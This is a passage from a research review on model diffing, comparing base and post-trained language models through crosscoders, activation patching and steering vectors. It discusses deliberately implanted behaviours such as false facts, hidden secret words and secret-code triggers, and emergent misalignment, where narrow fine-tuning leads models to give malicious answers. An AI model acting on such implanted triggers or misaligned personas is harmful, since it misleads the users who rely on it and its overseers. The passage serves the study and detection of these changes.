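Sinha and colleagues define a new latent much more loosely than Minder and colleagues do. Sinha and colleagues divide the length of a latent's direction in the trained model by the combined length of its directions in the trained and original models. In 17 of 18 runs, they counted a latent as specific to the trained model if this share was above 0.5, so its direction only had to be slightly longer in the trained model than in the original. Minder and colleagues' cut-off would be 0.83 on the same scale.

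These problems make the crosscoder percentages weak evidence about how many features each method changed. The probe results are stronger evidence, and they suggest that two methods can change a model's activations differently even when trained on similar preferences. Sinha and colleagues say that none of these results show which features cause the change in behaviour.

### What a count of changed latents measures

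Even for one pair of models at one layer, the number of latents specific to the chat model can be almost anything from a dozen to several thousand. Minder and colleagues give these counts for Gemma 2 2B:

| What counts as specific to the chat model | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Δ of at least 0.9 | 3,176 | 134 |
| Latent scaling ratio below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| Below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
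| Below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| Below 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

The L1 crosscoder has 24 times as many chat-specific latents as the BatchTopK crosscoder when they are identified by the length of their directions, but only 1/23 as many under the strictest scaling test. The BatchTopK column also has no natural gap at which to set a threshold. Its count keeps rising with the threshold, as one would expect if post-training strengthened many concepts by different amounts instead of switching a few on.

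The label also ignores direction. Of the 62,373 latents labelled shared in the BatchTopK crosscoder, 39% (about 24,000) have base and chat directions with a cosine of 0.9 or less, meaning they are at least 26 degrees apart. About 11,000 other latents are neither shared nor exclusive to one model, although some of these may never be active. If every latent that rotated or changed in strength counts as altered, then post-training altered a large part of the dictionary.

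Some of that rotation may be noise from training the crosscoder. The natural control would be to train a crosscoder on two late-pretraining checkpoints and count how many latents rotate by 26 degrees without any post-training. Without that control, 134 is too low as a count of everything that changed, and 24,000 is too high.

A small number of chat-only latents doesn't establish that post-training changed only a few mechanisms, because the number depends on the dictionary as well as on the training. At least four of the 134 respond to harmful or sensitive requests, and two of those are active on the same question about building a bomb. The four could be inputs to one refusal mechanism, or one concept that the dictionary divided into four. A larger dictionary might divide it further and raise the count without any change in the models. The chat-only latents are still useful as a list of places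 to look, and the cheese experiment shows that some of them affect behaviour.

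## Can these comparisons find a change that was put in on purpose?

Nobody has a full list of what ordinary post-training changes, so researchers can't check a list of chat-only latents against one. Instead, they fine-tune a chat model on one narrow thing, compare the result with the original, and see whether the comparison finds the change they made. They call the altered models "model organisms", a term from biology.

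Some of these models have learned a false fact, such as that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes. The chat model trains on thousands of documents, written by a language model, that treat the claim as true. Other models have learned to hint at a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it, or to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers. Some have learned a harmful habit, such as recommending risky investments.

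### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models, built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and the chat model it was built from on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of web text, then averaged the differences in middle-layer activations across samples at each token position.

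They interpreted the average in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating words, and recorded which words the model produced next. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top word was "Culinary". Second, they steered the model by adding the average to its activations while it answered. When they did this to the model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model gave investment tips.

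To avoid relying on their own judgement, the team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. They gave a second agent only the models' ordinary answers. A separate language model graded the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 roughly means the general subject is right.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
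|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The web text had nothing to do with baking or investing, so the fine-tuned models must have been representing their subject almost all the time. Averaging detects a constant shift like that well. Suppose fine-tuning changes the activation on each text by a vector of length 1 in a random direction, plus a constant vector of length 0.1. Over 10,000 texts, the random parts average out to a length of about 0.01, while the constant part stays at 0.1. The average is then almost entirely the constant part, even though the constant part was a small share of the change on any one text.

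### Why the traces look like overfitting

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cakes on every input, because nothing in the training data penalises this. Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested this explanation on three models fine-tuned on false facts. They replaced the part of each activation that lay along the averaged difference with the original model's value. This raised loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models, so the constant shift had been helping there. Loss on ordinary web text fell in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests the shift had made their predictions on that text worse. In Gemma it rose slightly, but by about as much as for control directions, so that result is inconclusive.

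The team also varied the training data by mixing different amounts of ordinary web text into the 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false ones weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened the traces.

The mixing result is better evidence than the result from using fewer documents, because mixing keeps the number of false-fact documents the same. Using fewer documents reduces training overall, and the models also learned the false fact less firmly. Mixing isn't a perfectly clean test either, because in Llama the false fact also weakened at the ten-to-one ratio, where the traces disappeared. In Qwen and Gemma the fact held up much better as the traces faded, which suggests that much of the constant shift was a by-product of uniform data and that the models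 could learn the fact without it.

A narrow fine-tune therefore has one dominant direction of change partly because its data have one subject. Tülu 3's SFT prompts have no single subject for a model to overfit to, and Minder, Slocum and colleagues found little or no readable trace of broad chat-style fine-tuning. In their tests of narrow training, the agent still identified the false facts about as well even when they subtracted the base model's activations instead of the chat model's, so that the difference also included all the ordinary post-training.

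They conclude that narrow fine-tunes may be poor stand-ins for chat training. But the missing trace doesn't show that chat training changes little, because the method averages over the opening words of random web pages. Latents for refusal are active on harmful requests, which are rare in that text, so a change to them would mostly vanish in the average. Narrow fine-tunes look sparser than ordinary post-training partly because their data produce one dominant shift, and partly because this method is best at finding such shifts.

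### A crosscoder for small changes

BatchTopK crosscoders favour shared latents, so they often miss narrow changes, which tend to be rare and weak. *Delta-Crosscoder* modifies the training in three ways to make these changes easier to detect.

The main alteration is an extra term in the loss:

λ × ‖(h_tuned − h_orig) − the sum of f(d_tuned − d_orig)‖²

Here h_tuned and h_orig are the two models' activations, f is a latent's activation, d_tuned and d_orig are its directions in the two models, and λ is 0.005. A standard crosscoder is trained to reconstruct each model's activations, and this one is also trained to reconstruct the difference between them. The sum covers only a reserved 80% of the dictionary, so shared latents can't contribute to reconstructing the difference. The reserved latents also have a separate limit on how many can be active, which is lower than the limit for shared latents.

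The last alteration puts more of the fine-tuned model's unusual behaviour into the training data. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten narrow fine-tunes. For each one, it examined the three reserved latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model. It counted a success if steering with a latent and the texts that activated it most strongly both linked it to the implanted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and a crosscoder that only sets aside some latents as shared succeeded on six. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of these crosscoders). They missed both false facts and all three Llama models trained on harmful advice.

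For the baking model, a single latent accounted for most of the effect. Steering the *original* model along that latent's direction made it endorse the 450°F oven. The result was weakest for the cat model, where steering had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

A method designed to find small differences might also produce false positives. To check this, the team compared two identical copies of Llama, and no latent stood out. This is an easy test because identical models have identical activations, so there is no difference to reconstruct. A harder test would compare the original with a copy trained on a little ordinary text, so that the activations differ even though nobody has implanted anything.

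In a run without the fine-tuning data, reported in the appendix, the most extreme latent had a score of 52.5, apparently the percentage of its combined length that belonged to the fine-tuned model. If so, its direction was only about 10% longer in that model than in the original. This is equivalent to 0.55 on the Δ scale for standard crosscoders, well inside the band for shared latents. The typical cosine between a latent's two directions was only about 0.2, so fine-tuning changed where the directions pointed but hardly changed their length. Crosscoders with different losses aren't strictly comparable, but a latent can evidently control an implanted behaviour without appearing on a list of latents exclusive to one model, such as the chat-only latents.

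The number of latents the method found also depended on the dictionary's size, even though the researchers knew what change they had put in. With roughly 17,000 to 20,000 latents in the dictionary, the method usually found one or two that controlled the behaviour. With about 114,000, it found around six, associated with different harmful behaviours.

### Predictions, answers and descriptions

Some methods have a more practical aim than listing latents. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces MNEME, which compares two models' sparse features on general text to predict side effects, such as worse performance in chemistry after a developer removes knowledge of biology. It needs no access to the fine-tuning data. Across five models and three kinds of training (removing knowledge, emergent misalignment and harmless fine-tuning), its accuracy was up to 95%. These predictions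 are useful, but they don't measure how many mechanisms changed.

Sparse features may also be unnecessary for this. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences in models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers, then groups and summarises them. The second runs the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looks for latents that are active at different rates. The two methods' claims were about equally accurate on new prompts, and the language-model method gave more general descriptions.

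Both methods found the harmful advice in a Qwen model trained on risky financial tips. Neither found the implanted change in a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to those prompts. Both methods use only text, so this comparison provides little evidence about crosscoders. Where researchers have compared internal evidence with answers alone, as in the GPT-5 agent's results, the internal evidence worked much better.

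Kempf and colleagues also found unintended changes. The Qwen model's answers shrank from an average of 496 tokens to 68, and it stated more falsehoods. Researchers who run a narrow fine-tune therefore know what they meant to teach, but not everything that changed. A latent for short answers would be a correct discovery here, but a grader might mark it as a false alarm.

A third approach skips the decomposition and trains a model to describe its own update. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 rank-one updates, each of which made a model show enthusiasm for one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt contained a secret code. They then trained another adapter on 4,660 of these updates so that a modified model would name its topic when asked. On the remaining 100 updates, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5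 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

But the adapters did poorly on kinds of update they had not been trained on. The one trained on topics scored 1.25 on updates that had taught the model a news story, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 codes right in any of five models. The researchers suspect that a trigger may be inherently harder to recover than the behaviour it sets off. Applying this approach to preference tuning would require a large set of labelled updates of the kind preference tuning makes, and those labels are missing.

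### Narrow lessons with broad effects

The harmful-advice models are the most interesting of these test cases because they learn much more than their training data contain. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of such answers in their work as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely removed the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

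A tiny update can cause this. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage*, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Turner and colleagues' risky financial advice. In a companion to the 2025 paper, Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different bad advice shifted along similar directions in activation space, and they used these directions to suppress misbehaviour across models. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports high cosine similarities between the weight updates from different harmful tasks, which suggests that the weights also shift along similar directions.

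Other experiments change activations rather than weights. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) added averaged activation differences from a narrow fine-tune to the original model's activations, which was enough to make it give harmful answers in unrelated fields. Low-rank versions of the differences kept much of the effect.

Nadaf's work may explain why one direction can have so much effect. Nadaf ran a chat model on identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in activations reflected the speaker's described character. Nadaf kept the four strongest directions of difference for each of four fields, including medicine and code. The four sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions, and the model had these directions before any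 harmful fine-tuning.

When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the untouched model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the fine-tune uses something already in the model, although it comes from one model. The blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so it may have kept the fine-tune from taking effect at all, rather than only keeping the habit from spreading.

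Some of the surrounding evidence is weaker. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 examples of safe advice corrected a misaligned model, and that further bad advice no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid correction disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They also found that a sudden turn in the adapter's direction, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't reliably coincide with misbehaviour. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, training on insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than training on the security-course version, so even the original contrast didn't reappear in that model.

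### How many mechanisms is that?

A rank-one update adds b(a · x) to a matrix's output, where x is the input, a · x is a single number, and b is a fixed direction. Any later component that takes its input along a direction r receives an extra (r · b)(a · x). The update has very little effect if b is unrelated to the directions most components use. But if b is the direction that already marks a reckless speaker, the update changes every component whose output depends on the speaker, whether the subject is medicine, money or politics.

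The number of changes here depends on what is counted. The weights changed along one direction in one matrix, but behaviour may have changed in hundreds of ways, one for each kind of question that now gets a bad answer. Counted by mechanism, there could be one change or none, depending, as with refusal, on whether a link between existing parts counts as a mechanism. So widespread changes in behaviour are not evidence of widespread internal changes, and a small update does not guarantee a small effect.

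The rank-one result also shows that a rank-one change is enough to produce the behaviour, not that training would normally produce it that way. The experimenters set the rank to one, and unrestricted training might reach the same behaviour through more spread-out changes. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, come a little closer to ordinary training, with rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained three versions, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

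They then restored the original outputs of each version's top five heads. Misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for the medical version, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers helped much less, so the effect was fairly concentrated in the top five heads but not confined to them. The test used only nine prompts. All three versions also shared a set of example answers written by the medical one, which may have made them look more alike than they are.

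### From implanted changes to learned preferences

The failures in these tests are more likely than the successes to apply to ordinary preference tuning. BatchTopK crosscoders produced the most trustworthy list of chat-only latents, the 134 found in Gemma. But in the Delta-Crosscoder tests, the same type of crosscoder missed at least half of the deliberate changes. The miss rate for Gemma could be lower, because the dictionaries in those tests were smaller and chat behaviour is more common in the training text than a false fact about Kansas voters. Even so, we can't assume that the list of 134 is complete.

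Finding an implanted change shows that a method can detect one strong change taught with uniform data. But preference tuning uses pairs of responses on many subjects, much of what it teaches applies only to certain requests, and nobody knows how many separate changes to expect. Minder, Slocum and colleagues studied 33 models, all trained on example texts rather than preference pairs. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the implanted change, which would at least remove the easiest clue.

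A closer test would hide a known preference in an ordinary DPO dataset. For example, researchers could label the response that flatters the user as preferred in 1% of the pairs, and scramble the labels in those pairs for a control run. They could then implant one, ten and fifty such preferences and check whether the number of changes a method detects rises accordingly. None of these studies varied the number of implanted changes this way, so a method that finds the right latent for a single false fact may still be useless for counting changes.

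## Which parts of the network carry learned preferences?

Counting changed weights and latents usually doesn't show which changes produce the new behaviour, because two models can differ internally without behaving differently. Researchers can test which changes matter by copying some of the tuned model's activations into the base model while it runs. If activations from a few components are enough to make the base model favour the responses people prefer, that is evidence that the change is sparse in location.

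### Copying activations between models

Activation patching usually involves one model and two inputs. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used two models and one input, a method they called cross-model activation patching. The researcher runs both models on the same text and records the tuned model's activations, then runs the base model again, replacing its activations at one chosen component with the tuned model's. The base model computes the rest with its own weights, and the researcher measures how far its output has moved towards the tuned model's.

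Activations can be copied between the two models because the tuned model started as a copy of the base model, so a given direction usually still means roughly the same thing in both. Copying a component's activations from the tuned model into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce the new behaviour. Copying the base model's activations into the tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on the tuned ones. A component can pass the first test and fail the second if other components have the same effect.

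The result also depends on what the researcher copies. The output of an attention head or an MLP is what that part adds to the residual stream, while the stream holds the sum of everything added so far. Suppose post-training makes each of 16 layers add one point to some preference score, and the layers don't affect one another. Copying one layer's addition transfers one point. Copying the residual stream transfers eight points if it is copied after the eighth layer and all 16 if it is copied after the last, even though every layer contributes equally.

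### One layer out of sixteen

The most direct claim that preference tuning is sparse comes from Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*. Chaudhury compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, on 80 pairs of responses from a dataset that Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants. The score for each pair was

log p(preferred response) − log p(rejected response)

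Replacing one layer's activations in the base model with those from the Instruct model raised this score most in the middle layers and had little effect in the early and late layers.

Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. The regression predicted the effect of patching for each pair of responses from the distances between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 got a nonzero coefficient. Finally, Chaudhury rebuilt the Instruct model's activations at layer 9 from their four strongest components and patched those into the base model, which had about the same effect as patching in the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment is "directional, sparse, and ultimately localized within a mid-layer bottleneck", while acknowledging that the evidence comes from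 one pair of models and a small sample.

I'd be cautious about all three results, starting with the patching.

The patch replaces a layer's hidden states, which hold the residual stream, so it carries over everything the earlier layers computed. The patched network is in effect the Instruct model up to that layer and the base model after it. A large effect at layer 8 shows that the layers up to that point jointly produce something the base model's later layers can use, but it doesn't show how much layer 8 itself contributes.

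The weak effect of the late layers is harder to explain. If the patch covers every token, patching the last layer replaces the base model's final activations with the Instruct model's, so after the output step the score should be almost the same as the Instruct model's own. A small effect there would mean that the Instruct model favours the preferred responses barely more than the base model does, and that the peak at the middle layers comes from combining the two models. If the patch covers only some tokens, the late layers could still affect the score through the unpatched tokens.

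It is also unclear how much of the result comes from preference tuning. Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it "DPO" in a figure. The model is a general chat release, so the comparison covers everything Meta's post-training changed, including the chat format and the ability to follow instructions. Isolating the effect of preference tuning would require checkpoints from just before and just after that stage. *MENTIS* (2026) sets up a comparison of this kind, between an instruction-tuned model and its preference-aligned successor.

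The LASSO coefficient is negative (−0.18), so patching helped less on pairs where the two models' layer 8 activations were further apart. We'd expect the opposite if a larger shift there meant more alignment. The distances at neighbouring layers are probably highly correlated, because each layer adds to the stream it receives. LASSO often keeps one of several correlated inputs and drops the rest, and it selects the right one only under strict conditions.

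A more basic problem is that the four components come from the Instruct model's activations, not from the difference between the two models' activations. Suppose every activation in the Instruct model is 10s + d, where s is a part that both models share and d is what post-training added. The strongest component is then almost exactly s, which the base model already has. Showing that the *change* is low-rank would require decomposing the differences. A useful control would be to patch in a four-component version of the base model's activations.

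The reported figures for the four components' share of the variance are also inconsistent, at about 15% in the text and 0.986 in the table. If the share is 98.6%, the reconstruction is nearly a full copy and would be expected to work, but if it is 15%, the patch discards most of what the model computed about its input. The average effects were 161.6 with four components and 160.3 with the full activations, so 0.986 isn't the ratio of the effects.

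An effect of 160 is also enormous, since it multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 10⁶⁹. The score sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each response, so it depends on response length. If a patch damaged the model enough to lower every token's log-probability by 4, and the rejected response was 40 tokens longer, the score would rise by 160 without any change in preference. Dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens would help rule this out.

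### Toxicity in GPT-2

Studies of individual neurons give different results. A neuron in an MLP computes a number, its activation, from the residual stream. It then multiplies a fixed vector, called its value vector, by that number and adds the result to the stream. If the value vector points towards the output vectors of insults, the neuron makes insults more likely whenever its activation is positive.

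Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such neurons in GPT-2 medium, an older model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. They trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and found the value vectors most similar to it, many of which promoted swear words or insults. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, with a deliberately toxic continuation as the rejected one in each pair. This training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

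The toxic value vectors were still there after DPO training. Every set of weights that Lee and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons were less active, because small changes in many earlier neurons had together shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them. The team calls this shift an offset. They also restored the original toxicity, which confirms that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it.

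Many of the neurons that produce the offset are nearly inactive. GPT-2's activation function gives small negative values, instead of zero, for many negative inputs. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training changes its value vector by δ, its contribution to the residual stream changes by −0.1δ. The team found that value vectors had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the offset, so the negative activations made their contributions change in the same direction as the offset.

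Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and spread out because DPO penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, but they didn't test this. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a similar penalty hardly affected the share of unchanged weights in reinforcement learning, although such a penalty could still make changes smaller without making them zero.

### Half of the neurons

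In Lee and colleagues' account, many weights change, but much of the effect on toxicity comes from quieting a few neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They started with each model before DPO, took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe, and set their activations to the average values those neurons had after DPO. This reproduced only a small part of DPO's effect:

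| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

Yang and colleagues then measured how much each neuron contributed to the toxic direction before and after DPO. The contribution fell in 52% to 58% of neurons and rose in the rest. The increases offset most of the decreases, leaving a modest net reduction.

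The neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell after DPO form four groups, according to whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and had a larger effect than DPO in the other two models.

The four groups are large, together containing about 57,500 neurons in GPT-2 and 239,000 in Llama. They were also selected by result, since they include only neurons whose toxic contribution fell. The patch therefore leaves out neurons whose toxic contribution rose, which probably explains how it could beat DPO.

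This is good evidence against the toxic-neuron explanation, at least in the larger models, but it doesn't rule out another small set of neurons being responsible. The team chose the 256 neurons for their similarity to the probe, not for how much DPO had changed their contribution. Ranking neurons by that change, then patching the top hundred, thousand and ten thousand, would show how concentrated the effect is. Patching in averages also removes any change that depends on the prompt.

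A change to half of the neurons can still have a simple description. Yang and colleagues imitated DPO without training by adjusting the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on how each neuron's value vector lined up with the probe. Toxicity fell at least as much as it did with DPO in all four models, though a measure of general text quality was slightly worse. In Llama, this edit changes about 250,000 neurons, but it can be specified with one direction and two settings.

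A single direction may work so well partly because the training pairs all differ in toxicity. The preference is therefore narrow, as in the fine-tunes that left readable traces on unrelated text. Even toxicity may have more than one component. When the team split it into three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one direction and increased it along another.

### Strengthening an existing circuit

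Training can also improve a part of the network that already performs the task. Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-7B tracks objects. The model reads a list of seven boxes and their contents, such as "The apple is in Box F", then completes "Box F contains the". The base model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

A circuit of 72 attention heads did as well as the whole model when the output of every other head was replaced with its average. Some heads in the circuit first gather information about the box in question, others then find the position of the matching object in the list and pass it on, and a last group looks up the object at that position.

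They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

| Model | Trained on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Pretraining only | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the fine-tuned models still used the original circuit. But that circuit's 72 heads didn't account for all the improvement. The team searched the two arithmetic models from scratch and found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. The additional heads played the same roles as the original ones.

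Cross-model patching helped to locate the improvement. Copying the outputs of the last group of heads from an arithmetic model into the base model raised the base model's accuracy to the arithmetic model's level. However, those outputs also reflect any improvements in the arithmetic model's earlier parts, which is a milder version of the problem with whole-layer patching. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably, even though the base model's own heads then had to look up the object, so at least some of the improvement happened before the last step.

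The number of changes again depends on the unit. Training strengthened one existing mechanism, which can also be counted as recruiting about 100 more heads out of 1,024. The circuit's 72 heads also aren't all of the machinery, because the team left every MLP in place when testing it. None of these models learned from preference pairs, and Vicuna, the one trained on conversations, hardly improved at the task. The study shows that fine-tuning can build on an existing circuit, but it doesn't show that preference tuning usually does.

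### Knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked which of four abilities post-training changes. They mainly compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their Instruct versions and with separate models post-trained only with SFT.

To locate factual knowledge, the researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and patched in activations from a true one about Paris. They did this at every layer and token, and mapped where the patch pushed the model's answer from "false" towards "true". The maps were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or more in the Llama models. Some of that agreement comes from the method, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, and any model has to read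 the names of the city and the country. A map from an unrelated model would have been a useful baseline.

Activations patched from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but activations patched in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently kept the base model's way of representing facts and added something the base model can't use.

Post-training changed the models' internal representation of truth very little. The team subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones to get a truth direction. The base model's direction classified statements in the tuned Llama models about as well as their own directions did, within four percentage points on six datasets. It also worked just as well as their own directions for switching the tuned models' answers between "true" and "false".

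Refusal appears to depend on a small part of the network, and post-training changed it much more. The base model's refusal direction had a low cosine similarity with those of the tuned models. Adding the base direction to the Instruct model's activations made that model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for its own direction. The base direction still induced refusal in the SFT model, which refused 85% of harmless requests when it was added.

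The low similarity between the base and tuned models' refusal directions doesn't necessarily mean that training created a new concept. Du and colleagues took each model's direction from the layer and token position where it was most effective, and directions from different places in a network can differ even without training. The base model also refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may mostly represent what the request is about, while a tuned model's may also represent the decision to refuse. That would fit Galichin and colleagues' finding that refusal reuses latents from the base model.

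The SFT model, trained only on example responses without preference pairs, refused 99% of harmful requests, about the same as the Instruct model's 98%. A component that controls refusal in a released chat model therefore may not be one that preference tuning changed.

To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which make the model's predictions more or less certain without changing which token is most likely. Largely the same neurons qualified as entropy neurons before and after post-training, and their weights were similar. The team concludes that these neurons don't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. But the team compared the neurons' weights, not their activations, so the same neurons could still be more or less active than before.

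### Does DPO add a single vector?

The offset that Lee and colleagues found suggests a very simple account of DPO, in which training adds roughly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the prompt. Part of the argument for this is exact. Let h be the model's final activation and let u_t be the output vector for token t. The probability of token t is

p(t) = exp(u_t · h) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(u_j · h) over every token j in the vocabulary. For a preferred token a and a rejected token b, Z is the same, so it cancels:

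log p(a) − log p(b) = u_a · h − u_b · h = (u_a − u_b) · h

The gap is the inner product of the activation h with u_a − u_b, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. For this pair of tokens, moving h in the direction of u_a − u_b widens the gap most efficiently. Adding α(u_a − u_b) to h widens it by α‖u_a − u_b‖², whatever the value of h.

But a dataset contains many pairs of tokens, each with its own difference vector. Suppose the output vectors for "tea", "coffee", "cat" and "dog" are all at right angles to each other. The direction for preferring "tea" to "coffee" is then at right angles to the direction for preferring "cat" to "dog", so moving along one doesn't affect the other preference. If the right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to another, the two directions are exact opposites, and any fixed vector that shifts the model toward the right answer on one question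 shifts it away from the right answer on the other.

A single vector can improve many unrelated pairs, but only a little for each. If the n difference vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the best shared direction is their sum. Moving a given distance in that direction gives each pair only 1/√n of the gain it would get from moving the same distance in its own direction, or a tenth for 100 pairs.

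Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) make the same distinction in *MetaSteer*. The equation doesn't imply a common direction when the tokens vary, so the claim that DPO adds an approximately fixed vector relies on a further approximation, which they take from Raina and colleagues. They also note that for whole responses the equation holds exactly only at the first token where the two responses differ. After that, the model's activations differ because the preceding text differs.

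### What one vector can do

Several studies add a preference vector to a model's activations instead of training its weights. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to train such a vector with an objective similar to DPO's, which makes responses that show a chosen behaviour more likely and opposite responses less likely. In *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) compute the vector without training, using about 100 preference pairs. They subtract the average activation on rejected responses from the average on preferred ones. Models with this vector did better on mathematics and programming tests than models trained with DPO.

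These results show that one vector can be enough to improve performance in a single subject, but not that DPO learns such a vector. One vector seems not to be enough for more varied data. *The Anatomy of Alignment* tested vectors computed from 1,000 examples in UltraFeedback, a broad preference dataset.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) reports that adding fixed vectors lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, but a method that adjusts the intervention to the context did better. It attributes the gap to fixed vectors having too little capacity for preferences that depend on the prompt.

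A large vector also harms the model's other abilities. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) showed in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that, under certain assumptions, adding a small vector improves the target behaviour in proportion to the vector's length, while the harm grows with the square of that length. If a vector has to be long to serve many unrelated preferences at once, the harm could soon outweigh the benefit.

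There is also some evidence that DPO does more than shift every activation equally. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) reports that full DPO training made the final activations for positive and negative examples of a behaviour easier to tell apart, and each group more tightly clustered. Adding the same vector to every final activation can't do this, because it moves both groups by the same amount and leaves the distance between them unchanged. (In the comparison of six methods by Sinha and colleagues, DPO made preferences harder to read in two of three models, so the separation may depend on the model or the data.)

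Even a rank-one weight update shifts activations by an amount that depends on the input, and a higher-rank update can also make the direction of the shift depend on the input. Requiring the shift to be a constant vector is therefore much more restrictive than requiring the update to be low rank, and the evidence for a constant shift comes mainly from narrow preferences such as toxicity.

### Fifty models with a favourite word

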